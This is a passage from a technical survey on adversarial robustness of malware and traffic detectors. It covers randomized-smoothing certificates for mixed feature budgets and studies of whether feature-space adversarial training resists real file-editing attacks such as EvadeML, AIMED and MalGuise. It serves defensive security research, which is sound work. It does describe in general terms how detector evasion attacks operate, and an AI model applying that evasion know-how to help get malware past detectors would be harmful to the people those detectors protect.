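A small change to the file barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, and the detector labels a share $p_A$ of the copies malicious. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority label stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

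$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses only the vote share, so it has to allow for the worst detector that could have produced that share. For each noisy copy, take the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the altered file is to produce that copy divided by how likely the original is. The worst detector casts its benign votes on the copies with the highest ratios, because those become more common after the change. For Gaussian noise, the share of malicious votes can then fall to

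$$p_{\text{adv}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \epsilon/\sigma\right).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.3 could lower the malicious share from 90% to 75%, which is still a majority.

In practice, the defender doesn't know $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of copies, using a lower confidence bound that limits the radius. With 200 copies and 99.9% confidence, this bound is only 0.966 even if the vote is unanimous, so the radius can't exceed $1.83\sigma$. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original detector, so the defender has to deploy the slower voting version.

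### Discrete noise and ties

Gaussian noise suits file sizes and entropies, and it can work for large counts. Rounding or clipping the noisy values before the detector reads them doesn't break the proof, because these steps can count as part of the detector. Gaussian noise suits yes/no flags less well. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to network features that include yes/no flags, and reports certified accuracy mainly at L2 radii of 0.05 to 0.15. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because no change that small can flip one. But flipping a flag changes it by 1, so a certificate with a radius of 0.15 doesn't cover an attacker who flips one. Li leaves a rigorous mixed certificate to future work.

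The alternative is discrete noise, such as flipping each indicator with probability 0.2. For example, an indicator might be 1 in the original file and 0 in the altered one.

| Value in the noisy copy | Share of copies, original file | Share of copies, altered file | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 4 |

Suppose the detector again labels 90% of the original file's copies malicious. The worst detector gives those labels to the copies with the lowest ratios. These include all the copies with a 1, which make up 80%, so another 10% must come from the copies with a 0. Those copies all have a ratio of 4, so a cutoff includes either all of them, for a total of 100%, or none, for a total of 80%. The usual solution is to include a fraction of the tied group, here half. After the flip, the malicious share is $20\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 80\% = 60\%$, so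 one flip is certified.

Ties are manageable when all the features are discrete, but combining the discrete calculation with the Gaussian formula is harder because the formula relies on a cutoff that can take any value.

### One threshold for both kinds of noise

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, add discrete and Gaussian noise at once. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is then the discrete ratio times the Gaussian ratio. Two copies with the same discrete value almost never have the same Gaussian ratio, so the continuous noise breaks ties between their likelihood ratios.

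Write $p_1(z \mid x_1)$ for the probability that discrete noise turns $x_1$ into $z$, $\gamma_1(z)$ for the discrete likelihood ratio, and $r$ for the size of the continuous shift. If the worst detector labels a copy malicious whenever the joint ratio is at most $t$, its share of malicious votes on the original file is

$$F(t; r) = \sum_z p_1(z \mid x_1)\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z)}\right).$$

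This share rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $t$ increases, so exactly one threshold $t^\star$ gives the observed share $p_A$. On the altered file, the same detector's malicious share is

$$V(x_1'; r) = \sum_z p_1(z \mid x_1')\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t^\star}{\gamma_1(z)} - \frac{r}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The theorem says that $V$ is the lowest malicious share that any detector with the observed $p_A$ could have after this change. The proof has five steps:

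1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the worst detector ranks copies by their likelihood ratio and applies a cutoff.
2. For each discrete value, the copies with a ratio of exactly $t$ lie on a flat surface in the continuous space. Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing exactly on that surface, so ties don't matter.
3. Only noise in the direction of the shift affects the Gaussian ratio. This reduces the problem to one dimension and gives the two formulas.
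4. A larger shift never raises $V$, so checking $r = \epsilon$ also covers every smaller shift.
5. The last step takes the lowest $V$ over all discrete changes within $d$. If it is above one half, the majority decision is certified.

With the same noise as before, $\sigma = 0.5$ for the continuous part and a flip probability of 0.2, the threshold for one flip and a continuous shift of 0.3 is about 3.34.

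| What the attacker changes | Lowest possible share of malicious votes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| Continuous shift of 0.3 | 75% |
| One flip | 60% |
| Both | 42% |

The two changes are certified separately but not together. Allowing the attacker to flip one indicator reduces the certified continuous radius from 0.64 to 0.16.

Running the detector on the noisy copies takes most of the computation. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 copies per input, and the certificate calculation added less than a second. The defender can try every discrete change when $d$ is small. With symmetric noise, such as flipping every indicator with the same probability, every set of $d$ flips gives the same answer, so one calculation is enough.

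The choice of discrete noise can make the certificate useless. Suppose the noise only turns indicators off, with probability $\beta$. Noisy copies of the original file then never contain a feature the attacker adds, so the votes on copies that do contain one could all be benign. After $d$ additions, the guaranteed malicious share of votes is at most $\beta^d$. With $\beta = 0.25$, one addition brings this below half. Delattre and colleagues found the same problem with noise that masked words an attacker appends to a text, so they replaced the words at random instead.

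### How much the joint certificate covers

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on ADULT, a census dataset with categorical and continuous features. They trained a linear classifier on standardised continuous features and one-hot categories. With no categorical changes allowed ($d=0$), over 30% of samples were correctly classified and certified at $\epsilon = 1.9$. With two allowed ($d=2$), none were certified beyond $\epsilon = 0.75$. They describe this small experiment as a sanity check, but it shows how much allowing two categorical changes weakens the continuous guarantee.

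The loss was much smaller in their main experiment, on a safety filter for images with text. Allowing one appended word fragment reduced the average certified image radius from 3.99 to 3.76. However, the filter flagged an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies (about 1 in 22,000) looked unsafe. A malware detector with that rule would be easier to certify, but it would also flag a benign program after very few mistakes on its noisy copies. Any report of such a certificate therefore has to include the voting detector's false positive rate.

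### Exact certificates for decision stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier joint certificate that does not use sampling. Its detector averages the scores of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump reads one feature and gives a score between 0 and 1.

Because each stump reads one feature, the defender can group the stumps by feature and calculate how noise in each feature affects its group's total. The noise is independent across features, so an algorithm can add the groups one at a time and track the probability of every possible total. This gives the exact vote share, though the defender must restrict stump outputs to a grid of about 100 values when building the model. The certificate is therefore deterministic, and its radius is not limited by a finite number of noise samples.

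The method adds no noise to categorical features. For each one, it finds the value that would lower the average score most, and it adds up the $d$ largest losses. If the three largest losses are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03 and $d=2$, the attacker can lower the average by at most 0.16. Noisy copies of a malicious file then have to score above 0.66 instead of 0.5 to count as malicious votes. The higher threshold is valid because a category change lowers every copy's score by the same amount.

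The next table shows the percentage of ADULT samples that the model classified correctly with a certificate, weighting both classes equally.

| Categorical fields changed | $\epsilon = 0$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 0.75$ | $\epsilon = 1.0$ | $\epsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
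| 3 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Model has no categorical features | 74.9 | 42.4 | 27.4 | 14.5 | 5.1 |

With two changed categories, the stumps still have certificates at a radius of 1.5, where the newer method has none. The two papers use different models and accuracy measures, so this isn't a clean comparison of the methods. Still, knowing the model's structure probably helps, since Delattre and colleagues' certificates have to hold for any detector with the same vote share. The last row also suggests that categorical features can be worth keeping even when an attacker can change them. At a radius of 0.75, the full model did slightly better with two of its eight categories under attack than the model without categories did.

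The method requires a very simple detector. Stumps can't represent an interaction such as "signed and low entropy". Horváth and colleagues say the method extends to single decision trees but not to arbitrary ensembles of them, so it wouldn't directly certify the boosted trees that Anderson and Roth released with EMBER.

### Network traffic

Two-part budgets are more developed in network security. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who pads packets, delays them and inserts dummy packets. Padding and delays change continuous or nearly continuous values, while insertion is a discrete change. CertTA includes both kinds of change in its noise and derives a joint guarantee. This fits the attacker better than a distance between summary statistics, because the noise imitates the attacker's changes to the traffic.

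Yan and colleagues tested CertTA with six traffic classifiers on two datasets against three attacks. They report that it gives much stronger guarantees than three earlier methods, with little loss in performance on unaltered traffic. One of those methods, *RS-Del* (2023), certifies sequences against a limited number of edits. Delattre and colleagues call CertTA's certification method ad hoc and contrast it with their own exact worst-case calculation.

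Yan and colleagues also pair the certified classifier with an anomaly detector. The certificate covers small changes, and the detector is meant to catch large ones because they look unusual. This is a sensible way to justify a budget, but it may not transfer easily to malware. Many harmless programs are large or import many functions, so a heavily padded malicious program may not stand out.

### What exists for malware features

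No published work appears to certify a malware detector against separate discrete and continuous budgets on its feature vector. Most malware certificates cover changes to raw bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these, along with CertRob, a detector that applies randomized smoothing to PDF features.

Their own method comes closest to certifying separate discrete and continuous budgets on EMBER. They divide the 2,381 features into groups of about 50. For each noisy copy, they set 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. They take a vote over 50 copies and report a single L2 radius from the formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the vote share.

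That formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature the attacker can change. Here, each feature gets noise in only about 8% of copies, becomes zero in 20%, and keeps its exact value in 72%. Suppose a feature has the value 0.10, and the detector labels a copy malicious if the value is below 0.105. With $\sigma = 0.3$, about 96% of copies are labeled malicious. If 48 of 50 copies are, the formula gives a radius of just over 0.2. But raising the feature by 0.01 flips the label of every copy that keeps the exact value, and the malicious share falls to 24%. The stated radius is therefore not a valid certificate for this kind of noise.

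The method may still help in practice. When Giri and colleagues added synthetic noise to rewritten malware, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 94.77%, while the smoothed detector's stayed at 99.86%. Without the noise, the ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten programs, so rewriting alone hardly tested either detector.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even a correct joint certificate uses an L2 budget for the continuous features. Which changes the radius covers therefore still depends on how the defender scales those features or, with the weighted budgets of Erdemir and colleagues, on the chosen weights.

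The L2 radius needed also grows with the number of continuous features. Li calculates that covering a change of 0.05 in each of 14 features takes a radius of 0.187, while covering the same change in all 2,381 EMBER entries would take 2.44. This growth is a problem for edits such as appending bytes, which can change all 256 byte shares at once.

The certificate remains valid when features depend on each other, because it covers every vector within the two budgets, including impossible ones. Li makes this point about the mean and standard deviation of packet delays, which can't vary independently. The certificate may understate robustness, though, because the worst vector may match no real file.

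A single edit can use up both budgets through its side effects, so the defender has to measure what the permitted edits do to real feature vectors before choosing $d$ and $\epsilon$.

The discrete budget also counts easy and hard flips equally. In the earlier example of a program with two suspicious functions, a certificate for $d=2$ covers the hard removals but not the easy attack of adding 11 common functions.

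Raising $d$ to 11 is difficult. With a flip probability of 0.2, three flips can't be certified even if the detector labels 99% of noisy copies malicious, because that share could fall to 48% in the worst case. More noise allows a larger $d$ but certifies fewer inputs. In the image-and-text experiment, raising the replacement probability from 0.1 to 1 increased the average certified text budget from 2.29 to 8, while the share of certified examples fell from 82% to 41%. Sparse malware features make this tradeoff worse. In a DREBIN-style vector with 10,000 mostly absent strings, a flip probability of 0.2 adds nearly 2,000 strings to each noisy copy, and the detector still has to recognise the app.

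## Testing whether Lp training stops realizable attacks

Researchers usually train malware detectors to resist altered feature vectors rather than altered files, because the files take much longer to make. This makes sense only if the resulting detectors also resist the files. Several groups have tested whether they do since 2019, and their results range from complete protection to none.

### The validation procedure

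Tong and colleagues treat the feature-space attack as a stand-in for the realizable one and measure how good a stand-in it is:

1. Harden one copy of the detector against the feature-space attack.
2. Harden a second copy against an attack that edits real files and confirms that they still do harm.
3. Run the real-file attack from scratch against both copies and the original detector, starting from malware that none of them saw in training.
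4. Compare the share of files that each detector still catches.

To harden a detector, they run the attack on malicious training files, add the altered vectors to the training data as malware, retrain, and repeat until the attack finds no new evasions. This usually takes more than one round. When they hardened the PDF detector SL2013 against EvadeML, the attack began to fail only after about six rounds, and the whole process took ten.

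A simple ratio makes the results comparable across detectors. Suppose the original detector catches a share $r_0$ of the attacked files, the copy hardened on vectors catches $r_v$, and the copy hardened on files catches $r_f$. Then

$$\frac{r_v - r_0}{r_f - r_0}$$

is the share of the achievable improvement that the cheap training delivered. With 20%, 50% and 80%, it delivered half. The ratio is meaningless if the original detector already withstands the attack, because there is nothing to improve.

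The attack has to run afresh against each detector, unlike the ready-made EvadeML files that Erdemir and colleagues used to test their weighted norms.

Every detector also has to be tested on the same malware. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and the attack gets 90 of them past it. Detector B catches only the 500 most obvious files, and the attack gets 25 past it. The attack success rate is 10% for A and 5% for B, so B looks more robust, although A still catches 810 files after the attack and B only 475. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, avoid this problem by attacking only files that all nine of their detectors catch. These files are the easiest to detect, so the success rates probably understate what an attacker could do with malware in general.

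Bugs can also distort the comparison. Earlier work reported that EvadeML evaded SL2013 every time. Tong and colleagues found that the code was scoring the wrong feature vectors, and after they fixed it, SL2013 stopped 16% of attacks.

### Four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues first ran this procedure on four PDF detectors. The features of SL2013 and Hidost describe a document's structure. Each one indicates whether the document's tree of objects contains a particular path, such as the path to a script that runs when the document opens. PDFRate-R uses the 135 public PDFRate features, standardised. PDFRate-B sets each of those features to 0 if its original value is 0 and to 1 otherwise.

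The feature-space attack starts from a malicious vector $x_M$ and looks for a vector $x$ that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \|x - x_M\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the malware score. The penalty $\lambda$ takes the place of a fixed $\epsilon$. The search changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points.

The real-file attack was EvadeML, which runs each altered PDF in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. Tong and colleagues used 40 malicious PDFs for retraining with EvadeML and 100 others for testing. The table shows the percentage of test files that EvadeML could not get past each detector. The last column is for a modified feature-space attack that is not allowed to change certain features.

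| Detector | Features | Original | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost | 961 binary | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 135 real-valued | 2 | 100 | 96 | Not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | 135 binary | 100 | 100 | Not needed | 100 |

Retraining on vectors gave 58% of the achievable improvement for SL2013 and 71% for Hidost. For PDFRate-R, it did slightly better than retraining on EvadeML's own files, though by only four documents.

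Mixed features don't explain where L2 retraining fell short. It worked on PDFRate-R, the only one of the four detectors with a mixed feature vector, so a distance with no good justification can evidently still produce useful training data. L2 retraining fell short on two detectors whose features are all indicators, even though L2 has a clear meaning there as a count of flips. Relaxation can't explain the shortfall either, because the search flipped whole indicators.

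Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the features describe structure or content. This is plausible, but the structural detectors also have many more features, and four detectors are too few to separate the two explanations.

The PDFRate-B result surprised the researchers most. Reducing the features to indicators raised robustness from 2% to 100% without any hardening. One likely reason is that most edits to a count don't change its indicator. For example, adding ten fonts to a document that already has fonts changes PDFRate-R's vector but not PDFRate-B's.

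L2 retraining made the detectors worse on unaltered files. PDFRate-R's AUC fell from over 99.9% to slightly below 99%, with the largest losses at false positive rates below 1.5%, where a malware detector has to operate. Retraining on EvadeML kept its AUC above 99.99%. L2 retraining also made Hidost detect significantly less malware at false positive rates below 1%.

### Fixing the conserved features

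The ordinary feature-space attack can delete the path to the malicious script, and the result still counts as a successful evasion. Retraining on that result then trains the detector to flag a feature vector that might correspond to a harmless document.

Tong and colleagues call a feature *conserved* if changing it on its own would break the malicious function. They wrote a procedure that finds such features automatically, which identified eight for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. They then repeated the feature-space attack with one extra rule,

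$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every conserved feature } i,$$

and left the L2 penalty as it was. This raised SL2013 from 62% to 87% and Hidost from 70% to 100%. It also recovered much of the performance on unaltered files that plain L2 retraining had cost. Protecting fewer than 1% of the features therefore repaired most of the gap, which is a very good return for so small a change to the threat model.

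Choosing those features by hand gave mixed results. Fixing only the JavaScript features, as an expert might, made SL2013 100% robust but left Hidost at 53%, below the 70% it reached with nothing fixed. Tong and colleagues also tried selecting features statistically, but only three of the eight that a sparse linear model picked as most useful for SL2013 were conserved. Features that predict malware well often reflect details the attacker didn't bother with, such as the author name, and are easy to change.

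The idea is harder to apply to mixed vectors. Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for indicators and suspect that continuous conserved features may be inherently harder to find. For a count, a lower bound seems more natural than a fixed value. A PDF whose attack needs one script can gain scripts, but its script count can't fall below one.

### Attacks that the detectors had not seen

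The detectors retrained on EvadeML look like the gold standard in the table, but they were brittle. Tong and colleagues attacked them with MalGAN, which uses a generative network to choose features to add. In most cases these detectors stopped none of the attacks, while the ones retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed stopped all of them. (MalGAN produces vectors, not PDFs, but Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects.)

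They also wrote an attack that hides key PDF elements from PDFRate's feature extractor. PDFRate-R stopped 30% of these attacks after retraining on EvadeML and 100% after retraining on L2 vectors. This is the study's best argument for feature-space training. A real-file attack produces only the evasions its search finds, whereas an L2 search can move in any direction and so covers changes that nobody has yet turned into an attack.

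A defender should therefore test with at least one real-file attack that was not used in training. Otherwise the detector hardened on real files has an unfair advantage, because it is tested on the same attack it was trained on.

### Botnet traffic and Windows malware

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues later made the same comparison on botnet traffic, Windows malware and text. They got opposite results for botnet traffic and Windows malware.

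The botnet experiments used neural networks trained on traffic from three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. The test attack was FENCE, which keeps related traffic features consistent with each other. Without hardening, the networks correctly labelled 0%, 84.85% and 70.84% of the attacked samples, respectively. After PGD training with an L2 budget of 12 on standardised features, all three reached 100%, the same as after training on FENCE itself, even though none of the PGD vectors satisfied the domain constraints that real traffic must meet.

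PGD training also reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, it lowered the AUC from 79.96% to 78.75%, while FENCE training lowered it to 71.91%.

The 100% warrants caution for two reasons. FENCE works on features, so nobody generated the altered traffic. AUC also doesn't depend on the detection threshold, so it would not show whether a network resisted the attack partly by flagging more traffic of every kind. The Rbot network had an AUC of only 63.52% to begin with, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

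For Windows malware, the detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. The test attack was AIMED, which edits real program files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues used each attack to alter 1,500 malicious files or their feature vectors, then retrained the forest on the results. The table lists MOEVA, the genetic algorithm used in Constrained Adaptive Attack, both with and without its constraints.

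| Retrained on | Altered samples that obey the constraints | Accuracy, unaltered files | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD vectors | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MOEVA vectors, no constraints | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MOEVA vectors | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED files | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

PGD training achieved 3% of the possible improvement. Its gain of 0.58 percentage points amounts to about six files in a test set of roughly 1,069 malicious files. Using 6,000 altered vectors instead of 1,500 made no difference.

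The two experiments count against the obvious explanation that PGD fails because its vectors are invalid. Training on PGD vectors worked on botnet traffic, even though every vector was invalid. On Windows malware, training on MOEVA vectors had no effect, although they all obeyed the written constraints.

### Comparing the direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the changes themselves. For direction, they measured the cosine similarity between the change $\delta_v$ from the cheap attack and the change $\delta_f$ from the realistic one:

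$$\cos(\delta_v, \delta_f) = \frac{\delta_v \cdot \delta_f}{\|\delta_v\|_2\,\|\delta_f\|_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that both attacks moved the vector in the same direction, and 0 means that they moved it in perpendicular directions. The measure of size, called aggressiveness, is the length of each change divided by the distance from the original vector to the nearest benign one that the model labels correctly. An aggressiveness of 1 means that the attack moved the vector by that distance.

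The table also includes one of the paper's text experiments, in which the low-compute attack misspelled words in film reviews and the realistic one substituted synonyms. For text, the vectors are the model's internal representations of the sentences, and the reference point is the nearest review of the opposite class.

| Data and cheap attack | Cosine similarity | Size, cheap attack | Size, realistic attack | Achievable improvement delivered |
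|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet, PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet, PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Film reviews, misspelling | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |
| Windows malware, MOEVA | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

On botnet traffic, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On Windows malware, PGD made small changes to almost every feature, while AIMED made large changes to a smaller set, including 266 features that it changed every time. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that training against an attack that takes little compute works when that attack resembles the realistic one in the direction and size of its changes and in the features it changes.

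That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the film reviews are an exception. Misspellings matched synonyms closely in direction and even more closely in size, yet training on them gave less than a third of the improvement. The explanation offered for text is instead that the misspelled reviews cluster in a few places while the realistic ones spread out.

The size of the changes is a serious confound in the Windows experiment, because the average AIMED change was about 2,000 times as large as the average PGD change. A few extreme files probably account for much of the AIMED average, since the standard deviation appears to be 629. A detector trained only on tiny changes is unlikely to withstand huge ones, whether or not the tiny ones are realistic. The cosine of 0.39 may also matter less than it seems, because two random directions among 24,222 features would usually have a cosine near zero.

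A larger PGD budget would not have fixed this. The largest PGD change stopped growing once $\epsilon$ passed 0.1, probably because the attack ends as soon as the label changes. PGD also ran against a substitute neural network instead of the forest, so its vectors may not have exposed the forest's weaknesses.

The experiment therefore shows that this PGD training failed, not that L2 training must fail on Windows malware. The result is still useful because many people would set up the training the same way. A fairer test would attack the forest directly and continue past the decision boundary until the changes were as large as AIMED's.

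Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) see this as a general problem in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. They write that earlier studies examined factors such as realism and confidence in isolation or relied on weak evaluations. Their framework, Rubik, tests adversarial training across datasets, feature representations, classifiers and training settings.

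### Does failing an Lp test imply failing a real one?

Failing an Lp test might be informative even if passing one proves little. Carlini and colleagues argue that Lp failure "almost certainly" implies failure under more realistic threat models.

The argument is sound whenever a realistic attacker can make every change in the norm ball. Let $B$ be the set of vectors in the ball and $R$ the set of vectors of files that the attacker can produce. If $B \subseteq R$, the attacker can use any evasion in $B$. This containment roughly holds for digital images but not for malware. Gimenez and colleagues point out that editing a program can't reach every vector near the original, so the evasion that PGD finds may lie outside $R$.

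A monotone detector provides a counterexample. Suppose a detector flags any program that imports at least three functions from a list of suspicious ones, and a malicious program imports exactly three. Removing one of these imports is an L0 change of 1 and evades the detector, so it fails the smallest possible L0 test on this file. But an attacker who can only add content will never evade it, however much they add. The same is true of MalSets.

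But Carlini and colleagues said "almost certainly", and one constructed example doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens. They were also writing mainly about images. Evidence from real detectors is more useful here.

EvadeML never evaded PDFRate-B, even though it can delete objects as well as add them. But the L2 search must have found evasions, because retraining PDFRate-B in feature space took several rounds. Tong and colleagues also tried a stronger version of an attack that imitates benign PDFs, and it had more success against PDFRate-B than the original version did. The evasions found by the L2 search may therefore have been an early sign of a weakness that EvadeML did not expose.

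When a model fails under an Lp attack, an evaluator can inspect the evading vectors to see whether the failure matters in practice. If they all depend on removing features that the malware needs, or on fractional values for binary indicators, the failure is weak evidence that real attackers could evade the model. If evasions remain after the evaluator restricts the attack to valid additions, the next step is to try to build a file that matches one of the evading vectors.

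### The Android competition

A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning tested the same Android detectors in both feature space and problem space. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and results. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested the detectors on 1,250 malicious and 5,000 benign apps from 2020 to 2022. Every detector had to keep its false positive rate at or below 1%.

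In the feature-count track, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.46 million DREBIN indicators. Some types of feature could only be added. In the real-app track, the attacker edited the apps themselves, again changing at most 100 features. The attack software kept only edits after which the app still built without errors. Both attacks were genetic algorithms guided by the detector's scores. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector caught.

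| Detector | No attack | 25 feature changes | 100 feature changes | Real apps, up to 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB (limits weights on unstable features) | 75.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT (network updated over time) | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

With 100 feature changes, Sec-SVM caught more than 20 times as much malware as C-PCT, but on real apps C-PCT caught three times as much as Sec-SVM. Anyone who chose between them by the feature-count results would have picked the worse detector for real apps. This agrees with Pierazzi and colleagues' earlier finding that counting feature changes overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

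The results are mixed for Carlini and colleagues' argument. DREBIN and SVM-CB performed very poorly in both tracks, as the argument predicts. DeepTrust doesn't fit, because it lost three quarters of its detections in feature space but almost none on real apps.

The tracks differ in the attacker's knowledge as well as in realism. Only the feature-space attacker knew which features the detector used, which may explain part of the gap in every row.

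DeepTrust's real-app score also needs a stronger test. The system passes each app through a sequence of networks and returns the score of only one of them. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say this makes its decisions unpredictable and hinders an attacker's step-by-step search. Carlini and colleagues warn about this kind of defence, because making evasions hard to find doesn't remove them. An attack designed for the sequence might evade the system much more often. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran the real-app test themselves and did not officially enter that track.

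Still, the result is encouraging for feature-space training. DeepTrust's two networks were trained on whole-feature flips, with limits of 100 and 75 changes, and the system withstood the only real-app attack it faced. The competition doesn't show how much the training contributed, because nobody tested the networks separately on real apps or trained a copy on edited apps for comparison.

### Windows benchmarks in 2026

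Li, Akil and Bertino ran the full comparison in both directions on a Windows detector that adapts to new malware each month. The detector converts each file to an image and classifies the image, so its features aren't mixed, but the test is otherwise very close to the one a malware defender needs. The low-compute attack was PGD with an L-infinity bound, and the real-file attack was MalGuise, which rewrites parts of a program's control flow without changing what the program does.

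| Detector | PGD success | MalGuise success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 13% |
| Trained on PGD, strongest version | As low as 3.2% | No consistent improvement |
| Trained on MalGuise files, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% |
| Trained on MalGuise files, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% |

Robustness to PGD did not carry over to MalGuise, or the reverse. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, nearly all the PGD-trained detectors did no better against MalGuise than the undefended one, and some did worse. PGD training also saved little or no time, although speed is the usual argument for it. It took 0.71 to 1.08 hours per monthly update, while making MalGuise files from recent malware and training on them took 0.76 hours on the same machine. Including the older malware raised the time to 18.4 hours and severely reduced detection of unaltered malware, for a gain of about two points.

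The undefended detector failed completely under PGD but lost only 13% of its detections to MalGuise. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, but PGD had full access to the model, while MalGuise saw only scores and could enlarge a file by at most 5%. Other real-file attacks may also do better than MalGuise against image-based detectors. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors and found that even its weakest attacks broke an image classifier also based on ResNet-18. That classifier's robustness score was 0.01 out of 1.

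Boosted trees trained on EMBER's mixed features, without adversarial training, had the best score in that benchmark, 0.80. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues measured the attacker's effort by edit distance, the number of bytes inserted or replaced, and some attacks inserted megabytes. Defences designed for small changes did poorly against changes that large. A neural network that reads raw bytes scored 0.79 without a defence and between 0.45 and 0.62 with six kinds of randomized or chunk-based smoothing. The undefended network reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may have scored well because much of the inserted content lay beyond that point.

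The benchmark leaves out adversarial training because it takes too long. The fastest published method for raw bytes needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the benchmark's training set is twice that size. The omission matters because *REPLICANT* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences with consistent empirical robustness. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call it the only one, but add that it doesn't work on reports of program behaviour without adaptation.

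Commercial products usually combine a detector like these with signatures of known malware and analysis of the program as it runs. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline and attacked it as a whole in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Attackers who knew more about the pipeline evaded it more effectively, and the attacks exposed weaknesses that tests of a single detector had missed. Letting the early stages filter out more files reduced computation but made the system easier to evade.
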